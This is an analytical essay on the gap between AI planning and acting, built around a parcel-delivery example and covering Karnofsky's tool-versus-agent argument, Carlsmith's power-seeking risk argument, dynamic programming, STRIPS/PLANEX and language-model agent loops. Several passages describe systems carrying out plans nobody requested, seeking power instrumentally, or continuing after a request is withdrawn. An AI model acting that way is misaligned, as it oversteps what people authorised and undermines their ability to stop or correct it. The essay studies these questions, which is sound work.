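# From Plan to Action: Why Planning Toward Outcomes Yields Action Sequences, and Whether a Planner Needs a Drive to Carry Them Out

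## The difference between working out a plan and acting on it

In artificial intelligence, planning is the search for actions that would lead from the present situation to a chosen outcome. Carrying out those actions is a separate step. A chess program can find a good move and leave a person to move the piece, and a navigation app can find the fastest route for a driver who then decides not to go. The distinction matters for AI safety because several arguments move from a system that is good at finding plans to one that acts in the world, and people disagree about what else is needed to get from the first to the second.

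Someone who needs to get a parcel into a locked office by noon might ask an AI system that knows the building, the couriers and the time. The system works out a plan: ring the front desk before eleven, ask whether the porter can open the office, book a courier for half past eleven, and give the courier the porter's name. Three versions of this system could act differently. The first prints the steps and stops. The second has a phone line and a courier account, and makes the calls when the person says "go ahead". The third hasn't been told about the parcel, but finds it in the mailroom's records, works out the same steps and starts ringing people.

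The plan's text is identical in all three cases, so it cannot explain why the phone rings in one case but not another.

### What the words mean

Consequentialist planning means choosing actions by predicting their results and scoring those results. The name can mislead, because moral philosophers use "consequentialism" for the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The term implies no moral theory here, so a burglar who plans a break-in is planning in this sense. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that chooses actions based on the outcomes it forecasts and its preferences among them. A planner's scoring rule is the standard it uses to rank its candidates. For the parcel, the rule could be as crude as one point if the parcel is in the office at noon and none otherwise, with a small deduction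 for the courier's fee.

*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives nearly the same conditions for what it calls deliberative action selection: explicit goals, possible courses of action with predicted effects, and a criterion for picking the best. The opposite is reactive selection, where the goal is only implicit in a fixed response. For example, a mailroom machine that sends every parcel to the front desk at eight is reactive. It may well deliver this parcel, but nobody can give it a new deadline.

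A plan is a description of actions, in order, that the planner predicts will lead from a situation to an outcome. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011) calls a plan a "recipe" that achieves the goal if someone follows it "under favourable conditions". Some computer scientists also call a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, a plan, but it helps to keep the two separate. Because a plan is only a description, a system can produce one without acting on it. A system can also act without a plan. In *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020), a robot with a task can simply pick the best method that applies in its current state, without drawing up an organised set of actions beforehand.

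A request is an instruction from outside the system that starts it planning or acting. Most of the awkward cases arise because requests differ in what they cover. "How could I get this parcel upstairs by noon?" covers only a plan, while "Get it there by noon" also covers the phone calls needed to carry it out. A standing request, which stays in force until someone withdraws it, can cover a parcel that nobody has mentioned. If the office manager said last month, "See to anything that turns up for this office," then a system that starts ringing people about a parcel this morning is doing what she told it to do.

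Unasked execution is carrying out a plan, or part of one, that no request covers. The self-starting parcel system does this if no standing request is in force. So does a system that is asked about the steps and books the courier anyway. If a system told to deliver the parcel also has the office key copied to make next week go more smoothly, only the copying is unasked. The boundary is unclear because people rarely spell out everything they are permitting, and two reasonable observers could disagree about whether the request covered the key.

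A drive is a state within a system that makes it start and keep pursuing an end without a new request. In the parcel system, it would be whatever starts the planning when an undelivered parcel appears in the records and restarts it when the porter doesn't answer the phone. An onlooker can observe a system carrying out a plan unasked, and a drive is one possible explanation. A misread request or a software fault would explain a single unwanted courier booking just as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that when a system plans or negotiates over several steps, it is easy to talk of its desires and ambitions, and that this can obscure what is causing the behaviour.

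### Three questions that run together

The person with the parcel cares about where it is at noon, but planning gives them a list of things to do at ten. We need to explain why planning toward an outcome produces actions, even if it seems obvious that it does.

After a system prints the steps for moving a parcel, someone or something still has to carry them out. To do this itself, the system needs a phone line, permission to use it, and a way to detect that the porter did not answer. It also has to turn "ring the front desk" into a particular number and particular words. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that operate computers and robots, points out that mistakes at this stage can make even a correct plan fail.

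Even if a planner already has the phone line and the permission it needs to act, it is unclear what would make it start carrying out a plan without a person prompting it.

People usually don't notice a division between working out a plan and acting on it. Someone who wants a parcel delivered thinks about how to do it, then gets up and does it. The word "goal" also obscures the difference because it has two meanings. It can mean the target against which a scoring rule ranks plans, and in that sense the system that only prints has a goal as much as the others do. It can also mean something a system is trying to get, and it is far from clear that the printing system has a goal in that sense.

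### Karnofsky's tool and agent

The best-known attempt to distinguish working out a plan from acting on it came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a small organisation (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) concerned with the danger from very capable AI. One of his three main objections was that its staff assumed such an AI would be an "agent" and neglected the possibility that it could be a "tool".

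Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the user can take, adjust or ignore. Karnofsky then wrote out each kind of program as a pair of instructions. The first instruction is the same for both, to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A", while the tool's second instruction is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also score well.

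He had already sketched the calculation as code in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, reproduced the sketch in his answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). In symbols it comes to

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} U(f(a, D)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions, $f$ predicts the outcome of an action from the data, and $U$ scores that outcome. The program runs through the actions, keeps the highest scorer, and ends with a line that reports $a^*$. Change "report" to "execute" and the tool becomes an agent, with every line above it untouched.

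Both programs contain the scoring rule $U$. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise, and that it is a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something. His point was that the tool works out what would make P large and prints it, but its two instructions, even together, do not amount to an instruction to make P large. He cannot have meant that a tool ranks nothing, since his own sketch has a variable called utility.

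The sketch also begins by building $U$ from the user's input, so a request starts the program, and would still start it if "report" were changed to "execute". Karnofsky's two-line agent therefore covers both the parcel system that makes calls when someone says "go ahead" and the one that makes them unprompted. His distinction concerns what causes a plan to be carried out, but leaves open what would cause a system to carry one out without being asked.

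Karnofsky thought that designers could make most or all existing software display its results instead of acting on them. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each. He was less sure that intelligence in general can be separated from action in this way.

Gathering information is a harder case because it can require action. The parcel planner may not know whether the porter is on duty, and finding out means ringing the desk. Karnofsky replies in the part of his essay that another LessWrong member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He says a tool takes its data as fixed, apart perhaps from a few safe lookups that its designers chose in advance. If more data would help, the tool prints that suggestion with its reasons, and a person decides whether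 to make the call. In the same passage he objects to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, often cited for the claim that advanced AI will have certain goals, because Omohundro defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish "by acting in the world". That definition assumes the disputed step, that an AI will act, without arguing for it.

Yudkowsky objected that "report" is less simple than it looks, because a system that picks its explanation by predicting how the user will respond is already choosing actions, in this case sentences, by their results. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, added that people judging a complicated plan depend on the system's summary of it, so a bad standard for summaries could do as much harm as a bad agent.

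Karnofsky later changed his mind in part. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, may make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, though he did not give up on tools altogether. He had also expected AI researchers to be using something like his distinction as a reason not to worry, and when he found that they weren't, he became less confident that it was important at all. That seems a weak reason for doubt, since it concerns what researchers were talking about more than whether the two instructions can be separated.

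### Why the answer matters

The argument that depends most openly on the distinction is Joseph Carlsmith's. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out a six-premise case that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The case is limited to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. They have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would lead to. They also engage in "agentic planning", meaning that they "make and execute plans" to achieve their objectives, using some model of how the world works.

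The last condition is included because the argument depends on the usefulness of power. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with many objectives, so a good enough planner will tend to find plans that involve getting them. This tendency affects what a system does only if the system acts on the plans it finds.

Carlsmith says explicitly that a system that merely generates plans does not meet the condition. His example is a language model in the style of GPT-3 that receives the opening words of "an excellent business plan" and continues the text. But he also allows that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent, because the condition depends on how the system selects its output. The parcel system does not meet it if it prints certain steps because people tend to write steps like that in such cases. If it instead chooses its words by predicting which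 ones will get the parcel to the office, it meets the condition, even though it can only display text and the printout might be the same in both cases. On the most natural reading, Karnofsky's tool does not meet the condition, because it ranks deliveries by their results but does not choose what to print by predicting what the printout will cause.

Carlsmith does not require a drive either. He notes that a system can be an agentic planner when it has a task and have no ongoing objectives when it doesn't. He counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, as an agentic planner. He excludes thermostats and forest fires because they do nothing close enough to planning. The parcel system that waits for "go ahead" therefore meets the condition, as does the self-starting one. Showing that an AI system has no inner urge to act is not enough to show that Carlsmith's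 argument doesn't apply to it. Carlsmith acknowledges that these concepts are slippery, and says confusion about them is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

### The answers on offer

The main positions on what stands between a plan and its execution are these:

- Karnofsky's view in 2012 was that execution is a separate instruction, which designers can leave out, and that a planner without it wants nothing.
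- A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* places the problem in the search for powerful plans rather than in the system that acts on them, a position close to the one Yudkowsky took in a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.
- Arbital raises the possibility that a capable enough planner has to choose its own thoughts by their results, which would put a kind of acting inside the planning.
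- Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that a belief about how to get something moves nobody who has no desire for it.
- Others take wanting to be a pattern of behaviour, namely reaching the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever the inner cause.
- On another view the pursuit of outcomes comes from training, because a system that earns reward for results may learn to go after results without anyone having written an instruction to execute.
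- The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, looks to usefulness: systems that can act will be more capable and worth more money than systems that only advise, so people will build the ones that act.

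## Why choosing by outcome gives a sequence of actions

Karnofsky's sketch describes picking one action from a set. But getting a parcel into a locked office takes several actions in a workable order, so a planner for that job has to compare whole sequences. The mathematics for this predates most of AI. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) considered a system whose state changes with each decision, where the goal is to choose a series of decisions that maximizes some function of the final state. Researchers in automated planning still work with nearly the same elements.

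### From a score on outcomes to a list of actions

A state is a description of how things stand at one moment: where the parcel is, whether the porter has agreed to open the office, how much money has gone on couriers. An action is anything the planner treats as open to choice. A transition model, written $\gamma$, takes a state and an action and gives the state that the planner predicts will follow. It gives nothing if the action is impossible in that state, as it is impossible to tell a courier something before there is a courier. A score $U$ puts a number on the state at the end. With a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$ and room for $T$ steps, the planner returns

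$$(a_1^*, \ldots, a_T^*) = \arg\max_{(a_1,\ldots,a_T) \in A^T} U(s_T), \qquad s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

In words, it runs each possible sequence forward through the model and keeps the one with the best ending.

The answer consists of actions because the planner can't vary anything else. The starting state describes this morning, the transition model describes how the building and the couriers work, and the score comes from the request. Ranking end states instead would be much quicker, but it would only put "parcel in the office at noon" first, which the person already knew. They needed something they could do to get the parcel there, and an end state doesn't include that.

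The answer is a sequence because no single action leads from the starting state to a good ending. Whether it takes several actions depends more on the building than on planning. Someone with a master key standing next to the parcel would need only one.

This argument is partly circular, since the definition takes actions as input and returns actions. But the argument also depends on two facts that don't follow from the definition: the outcomes people ask for usually take several steps to reach, and each step changes what the next one can achieve.

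Ringing the front desk also earns no points in itself, since the score applies only to the final state. The planner includes the call because the final state would be worse without it. Carlsmith's worry about power depends on this feature of planning.

### What the search costs

Suppose the planner can ring the front desk to find out which porter is on duty, ask that porter to open the office, book a courier for half past eleven, give the courier the porter's name, or wait. It takes one of these five actions in each of the six quarter-hour slots between ten o'clock and half past eleven, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible sequences.

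Very few of the possible sequences work. The planner can't ask the porter before it knows who he is, and it can't pass on his name until he has agreed and there is a courier to tell. If it never repeats an errand, the four errands can be done in only three orders. The two waits can fall in any of 15 pairs of slots, so 45 sequences get the parcel into the office, about one in 350 of those possible. All 45 score the same, so there is no single best plan, and the planner needs some way to break the tie.

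If the porter is away all morning, none of the 15,625 sequences works, but the formula still returns one because some sequence always has the highest score. If the score includes a small deduction for the courier's fee, the highest-scoring sequences are those that never book a courier, including six waits in a row. A planner that should report when a goal can't be met therefore needs to test whether a sequence meets the goal, as well as rank the sequences.

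A computer can check 15,625 sequences instantly. But each extra step multiplies the number by five, so with twenty steps there are about 95 trillion. Bellman used the term "classical approach" for listing every sequence and comparing the results, and he thought it was often impractical even for a moderate number of stages.

At ten o'clock the planner can't yet ask the porter or brief the courier, so without checking any later steps, it can drop all 6,250 sequences that begin with either action.

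A larger saving comes from noticing that different histories can lead to the same situation. Ringing the desk and then booking the courier leaves things exactly as they would be the other way round, so the planner needs to work out the rest of the morning only once. Bellman built his theory on this point, which he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions have to be the best ones for the state it produced. If $V_n(s)$ is the best score that the planner can reach from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, then

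$$V_n(s) = \max_{a \in A} V_{n-1}(\gamma(s,a)), \qquad V_0(s) = U(s).$$

The planner works backward from the end. In the parcel problem, the completed errands can form only seven combinations. With six slots and five actions, the planner makes at most 210 checks (7 × 6 × 5) and gets the same answer as it would by going through all 15,625 sequences.

Subgoals also reduce the search. If the planner first aims for "the porter has agreed by a quarter to eleven", it has 125 three-step sequences to search before that point and 125 after it. For a problem with ten choices at each of twenty steps, the full search covers $10^{20}$ sequences, while five stretches of four steps come to 50,000. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that solving a problem in outline first, then filling in the detail, can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. The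 proof needs assumptions that real problems may not satisfy, mainly because the stretches can interfere with each other. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, mention a robot picking up an object, where the angle of its grip may limit what it can do with the object later. A planner that chooses the grip separately can achieve that subgoal and then be unable to complete the rest of the task.

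Large language models can produce long plans without explicitly running any of these algorithms. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 newly generated tasks in a formal planning language and checked every answer with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, and GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps. GPT-3.5 had solved none. In its visible reasoning on block-stacking tasks, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers. This procedure works from any starting arrangement and avoids most of the searching. It can waste moves, but Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so extra moves didn't lower Gemini's score. The formula defines a good answer, and a system can find one by search, by a fixed procedure,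 or by some mixture that nobody has worked out yet.

### When steps can fail

So far the model's predictions have always been correct. Suppose instead that a plan has ten steps and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten work is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the planner notices each failure and can try that step once more, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds with probability $0.9975^{10}$, or about 97.5%.

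A spare attempt helps little if nobody notices which step failed, and it does more harm than good if the failed attempt has caused damage.

A fixed list of actions has no place for "if he doesn't answer, ring again". The best answer is now a policy. For the parcel it would be a table with up to 42 entries, one for each combination of completed errands and time slot. Choosing a policy by listing all the possible tables is hopeless, since there are more than $10^{29}$ of them. Bellman's method still works, with an average over what might happen in place of a single prediction:

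$$V_n(s) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}(s').$$

He used "policy" for a sequence of decisions as well, but he recommended working out a prescription that gives the decision for any current state, which is a policy in today's sense. His practical reason was that someone who knows what to do now doesn't yet need to know what to do later.

Chance alone doesn't make a policy necessary. One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a single delicate machine. Each time the machine goes into a mine, it either brings out a fixed share of the remaining gold or breaks down for good. The outcome is uncertain at every stage, yet the owner could write out the full list of choices on the first day, because a breakdown leaves nothing to decide. A policy does better than a list only when an observation along the way, such as the porter not answering his phone, could change the planner's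 best next step.

Working out a complete policy can take too much computation because it covers situations that will never arise. A common alternative is to compute one sequence, take its first step, look at the result and compute again. Daneshi and colleagues note that most research on planning leaves out execution, although robotics and space exploration have studied the two together for decades. In their demonstration, a conventional planner draws up a travel plan and language-model agents make the bookings. If a booking fails to go through, the agent tries again. If it goes through but conflicts with the rest of the plan, for example because the flight lands too late, trying again would only repeat the mistake, so the system updates its description of the state and makes a new plan from there.

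Daneshi and colleagues expect agents to fail sooner or later, so they also suggest choosing plans that keep replanning possible, for instance by avoiding states from which the goal can't be reached. This would break the tie among the 45 parcel plans. A plan that does all four errands before both waits leaves half an hour for a second call to the porter. A plan that waits first leaves no spare time, although the two score the same when nothing can go wrong.

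### Offline planners and online agents

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) formally distinguishes planning everything beforehand from planning along the way. It defines an offline planner as a system that takes a task description and returns either a complete plan or a statement that no plan exists. The planner can run any amount of internal computation, including many calls to a language model, but it receives nothing from the environment beyond the description. An online agent takes the history of everything it has done and observed, and returns its next call to the environment. That call can inspect the state without changing it, perform an action, or end the attempt.

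They use the word "agent" only for systems that act on an environment, and they count sensing as acting. So Karnofsky's tool would become an online agent as soon as it made one of the safe lookups he was willing to allow.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent with enough calls can always do at least as well as an offline planner. The agent can look up the task, run the offline planner internally, and carry out the resulting steps. In their environment, the calls needed are four lookups, one call for each step, and one call to finish. The proof assumes that the world is predictable and that nobody else changes it, so the state the agent finds always matches the plan.

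They then tested four language models on 50 tasks written in ordinary English, ten of which were impossible. The tasks ranged from stacking blocks to finding suitable beds for hospital patients, and the shortest solutions took between 2 and 63 actions. They checked every step against a hidden formal model. In the online tests, attempting an action that was impossible in the current state ended the run.

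The best offline result was 77.5% of the solvable tasks, from GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step. The best online result, also from GPT-4o, was 40%, and every model did worse online than offline. The proof rules out the environment as the cause. Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh look at the state, and impossible actions accounted for 84% of their failures on solvable tasks. Adding a second model call to criticise each proposed action didn't help, and it made far more runs run out of calls.

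Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that failing to look can't be the full explanation, because offline planners don't look at all. They suspect that the agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. This would fit the formula, in which the first action of the best sequence is best only because of where the whole sequence ends. An agent that picks $a_1$ without working out the rest of the sequence has no predicted ending to score.

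The models were also poor at recognising impossible tasks, doing so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts. A maximiser with no goal test would behave similarly, though we can't tell from the experiment whether the models work that way internally.

These figures describe an older generation of models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training for long reasoning and ran each combination of model and method only once. They also made every impossible action fatal, which penalizes agents that could otherwise have learned from an error message. The newer models that Corrêa and colleagues tested are much better at planning, but they had no tools and only had to write plans, so we can't tell from their scores whether the gap between planning and acting has closed.

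### Searches that return something other than actions

A search returns the kind of thing it searches through. A chess program may search thousands of lines of play and select one, but it returns only the first move of that line. It usually discards the rest because it will search again after the opponent replies.

An engineering program that compares bridge designs predicts how each would behave under load and returns the dimensions of the best one. It chooses by predicted results, but its output contains no actions. Someone still has to plan the construction, and only that plan resembles the "path through time" that Yudkowsky takes every plan to be.

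The lines of a proof come in order because later lines depend logically on earlier ones, but nobody has to carry them out. Each line must follow from earlier ones, and checking this, unlike checking a plan, requires no prediction about the world.

One established method of automated planning translates the task into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a plan of a given length exists. It passes the formula to a general-purpose solver, which returns a list of trues and falses. A person or another program then interprets an entry such as "desk call at ten: true" as a phone call. The solver would process a question about circuit wiring in the same way, so whether its output is a plan depends on how the task was translated into the formula and how the list is translated back.

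### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimisation" for two kinds of process. In one, selection, the process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and move on without losing anything. Only the final output matters. His standard example is a program that tries one setting after another for a neural network and returns a good one.

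A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has sensors and a way to steer, but it flies only once. Each adjustment affects both the result and which adjustments remain possible. We can compare how well the missile did with how well it might have done on other paths, but it never took those paths, so the comparison depends on how we imagine them.

The parcel planner's search is selection, because it can book the courier in its model 3,000 times without calling one. Acting that morning is control, because ten o'clock comes only once. The chess program does both, since it has to play a single game well and uses a search to choose each move. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a powerful controller. The search can only find what looks good according to the system's model, while the controller's success depends on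 what really happens, so he compares confusing the two to confusing a map with the territory.

A system can push the world towards an outcome without having a plan. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees by control alone, without comparing any options, and Demski notes that a more complicated device of the same kind might not represent its target temperature anywhere. A planner can also have a plan without acting on it.

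Demski tried to sharpen the distinction between selection and control. His best attempt was to call selection offline, because only the end product counts, and control online, because every step counts. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection but happens live, with real organisms. He also considered whether the two words describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused. The distinction is clear enough in the parcel example, because trying a phone call in a model and making one affect the porter so differently.

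### The best sequence is a computed value

The maximisation produces a list of actions but does not carry them out. In the formula, $a_1$ is an input to the transition model, $s_1$ is a prediction, and no term stands for $a_1$ taking place. The list is easy to mistake for the actions themselves because a phrase like "ring the front desk" can name both an entry in the list and the call itself. Likewise, a policy's entry for ten o'clock is only an entry in a table.

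The online agent rings the desk only because its definition connects it to an environment in which certain outputs change the state. Bellman built a similar connection into his theory by treating each decision as equivalent to a change in the state of the system. That is reasonable for a factory manager who will do whatever the calculation recommends, but not for a planner that prints its answer and stops, because even its first decision doesn't change the state.

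## What must be added before a plan is carried out

To deliver the parcel on its own, a system needs seven things besides the plan. Connecting the planner to a phone would be enough if every call went as predicted, but the porter may not answer, the courier may be late, or a colleague may already have carried the parcel upstairs.

| Part | What it does for the parcel | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
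| Channel to the world | Turns "ring the front desk" into a call | The steps stay on the screen |
| Permission | Lets the system use the phone and the courier account | The courier firm rejects the booking |
| Trigger | Starts the first step | The system has a finished plan and does nothing |
| Check on results | Finds out whether the porter answered | A courier arrives at a locked door |
| Replanning | Looks for another way in if the porter is away | The system keeps to a plan that can't work |
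| Memory of the goal | Keeps "in the office by noon" available after an interruption | The system can't tell which steps still matter |
| Stopping rule | Ends the work on delivery, or when delivery is hopeless | The calls go on after the parcel has arrived |

A machine needs only a channel, permission and a trigger to carry out a plan if nothing unexpected happens. A player piano, for example, has hammers and a lever that starts it, and it plays the roll to the end even if a string has snapped. The other four parts belong to an execution loop, which takes a step, observes the result, and then takes or revises the next step.

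Permission can mean either technical access or authorisation. A courier's website accepts any booking made with the right password, so a system that has the password can book a courier whether or not anyone has authorised it to. Sienicki and Sienicki treat access as a separate condition from capability and autonomy, partly because a system's effects depend on which actions other people let it take.

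### Shakey's planner and executor

The Stanford Research Institute built the robot Shakey between 1966 and 1972. It was a wheeled vehicle with a camera and a push bar, and a computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes five levels of control. The vehicle was the lowest level, followed by simple motions such as rolling, and then built-in routines such as pushing a box. A planning program called STRIPS put these routines in order, and a separate program called PLANEX carried out the plan.

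In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) called an entry in a plan an "operator". An operator changes the computer's model of the world. They used "action" only for what the robot does.

PLANEX worked out which facts had to hold before each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, called each such set of facts a kernel. If $P_i$ is the set of facts that step $i$ needs and $A_i$ is the set it makes true, then

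$$K_i = P_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus A_i),$$

where the last kernel, $K_{n+1}$, contains the facts that make up the goal. Before each step, PLANEX tested the kernels from last to first. If the goal's facts held, it stopped. Otherwise it took the latest step whose kernel held, and if no kernel held, it asked STRIPS for a new plan.

Suppose the parcel plan is to ring the desk, ask the porter, book a courier, and give the courier the porter's name. The kernel for the last step contains three facts: the system has the porter's name, the porter has agreed, and a courier is booked. If a colleague has already booked the courier, this kernel holds as soon as the porter agrees, so the system skips the booking. If the porter later changes his mind, the latest kernel that holds is the one for asking him, so the system asks again.

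Fikes traced how this would work for a robot told to push three boxes together, whose model had three errors. Box 1 was already beside box 2, but the model put it somewhere else. Another box, missing from the model, stood in the way. A door that the model listed as open was closed.

STRIPS writes a six-step plan from this faulty model. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the missing box, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX repeats the step. This time the robot finds nothing where box 1 should be, takes another picture and corrects the model, which now shows box 1 beside box 2. PLANEX skips the first push and sends the robot towards the next room, but the door is closed. No kernel now holds, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors to fetch box 3. PLANEX then returns to the original plan for the final push, the only one of the six steps that goes as planned.

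Fikes limited replanning by letting STRIPS plan toward any kernel of the old plan. A step or two was often enough to get the robot back to a point where the old plan worked.

The rule sets no limit on repeats. If the porter doesn't answer his phone and nothing in the model changes, the kernel for calling him still holds, so the system would keep calling him. It therefore needs a stopping rule that covers failure as well as success.

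Shakey's execution program, PLANEX, could retry steps, skip them and ask for new plans without further instructions, but it depended on a person to start a task. Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics* describes PLANEX as accepting goals from the user, then calling STRIPS.

### How long to keep to a plan

Testing a plan before every step takes time, and in some jobs the situation changes before the test is finished. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) discusses this problem using the example of OASIS, a system on trial at Sydney airport that calculated when and in what order aircraft should land. If OASIS recalculated everything whenever the wind shifted, the answer might come too late to use, but if it never recalculated, aircraft might follow a sequence that no longer worked.

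Their solution was a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program. Its beliefs are its stored information about the situation, and its desires are its objectives and their priorities. Its intentions are the courses of action it has adopted, an idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. "Desire" here names a component, and its contents can come from outside the program. One of Rao and Georgeff's examples is a request to land a particular flight at 19:00.

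In each cycle, the program reads a queue of events, lists the options they open up, and adopts some as intentions. If an intention calls for an action now, the program takes it, then reads any new events. Finally, it drops the intentions it has achieved and those it now classifies as impossible. Each plan in its library specifies an event that can trigger it and the conditions that must hold before it can run.

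The part of OASIS that scheduled landings kept to its sequence until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone didn't make it start over.

A program like this also has to record failed attempts. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, point out that a thief who fails to rob a bank is in a different situation from one who never tried. Similarly, a failed courier booking may already have charged the office's card, so the program can't make its next plan as if nothing had happened.

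Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed program rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A single-minded program accepts new beliefs and drops an intention if they rule it out. An open-minded program also accepts changes to its desires.

These differences matter when someone tries to withdraw a request. Suppose the office manager says, "Leave the parcel, I'll fetch it tomorrow." The porter is still on duty and delivery is still possible, so a single-minded system would carry on. An open-minded system would stop if it treated her message as a change to its desires. A better planner wouldn't make the single-minded system stop, because that system's plan may already be good.

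### Language-model agents

In a language-model agent, much of the execution loop consists of text. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a simple version of the loop. It expands the set of actions available to the model, $A$, to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so the model can produce either an action or a "thought".

A thought's only effect is to join the context, the text that the model reads before its next output. An action, such as a search, goes to outside software, which runs it and adds the result to the context as an observation. The loop ends when the model chooses the action "finish". *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on language models for industrial 3D printing, describes the same cycle.

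In the parcel example, the model might write, "The desk doesn't know who is on duty, so try security," followed by an instruction to call the security office. The model produces both as text, and the phone rings only because the surrounding software treats the second as a command.

It is less clear whether the thoughts improve the plans. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the method on a set of simulated household tasks and concluded that its success came from how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the new task, not from mixing reasoning with action. Even swapping in synonyms could affect the results. The study used models that are now old. It also concerns the quality of the model's choices, which doesn't affect whether the loop carries them out.

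Robotics has moved in a similar direction. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (Yan, Jia and Yang, 2026) contrasts older robots, which often made a plan and then tried to carry it out, with newer ones that check their assumptions and revise the plan as they go. Shakey is a partial exception, since its PLANEX program was already checking and revising plans in 1971. Memory seems to have changed more. A robot that works in the same building for months has records of earlier tasks and needs a way to tell which are out of date after people move furniture or close doors. According to Yan and colleagues, this information usually stays within a single robot.

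A language-model agent's goal is often just a written instruction in its context. If the surrounding software deletes old text to make room, it can delete the goal too, so developers may store the goal separately and reinsert it at each step.

Storing the goal also lets the software run the agent on a timer. Every hour, it could give the model the latest mailroom records and the instruction "Get any new parcels for the third floor to their offices." No one has to request each run, and the model computes nothing between runs. "Finish" ends one run but leaves the timer going, so anyone who wants to stop the deliveries must also cancel the schedule. An always-on agent can work in much the same way, except that a new email or mailroom record starts the loop instead of a timer.

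### One planner in three wrappers

The code around a planner, or its wrapper, determines what happens to the plan. The same planner could sit inside any of these three:

```
plan(state, goal):
    return the action sequence with the best predicted result

PRINT THE PLAN
    when a request arrives:
        print plan(request.state, request.goal)

CARRY IT OUT ON REQUEST
    when a request arrives:
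        repeat until the goal is met, hopeless or withdrawn:
            steps = plan(look(), request.goal)
            do the first of steps

RUN CONTINUOUSLY
    goal = the goal saved at installation
    repeat every minute:
        state = look()
        steps = plan(state, goal)
        if score(steps, state, goal) > score(nothing, state, goal):
            do the first of steps
```

All three wrappers call the same `plan`, which returns the same sequence when given the same state and goal, because neither input identifies the wrapper that made the call. Carrying out the plan takes two more commands: `look`, which checks results, and `do`, which acts on the world. Permission doesn't appear in the code because it depends on which phones, accounts and doors `do` can reach.

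The continuous wrapper runs on a clock instead of waiting for a request, so it is the only wrapper that can book a courier when nobody has asked for anything. The change takes only a few lines of code, which is roughly Yudkowsky's point in his remark about one line of "outer shell command".

A plan can easily score higher than doing nothing. Suppose a delivered parcel is worth one point and the courier's fee subtracts 0.05. If there is a 90% chance that a colleague will take the parcel up anyway, doing nothing scores 0.90. Booking a courier raises the chance of delivery to 97% and scores 0.92, so the system books one. Most people would probably have left it to the colleague.

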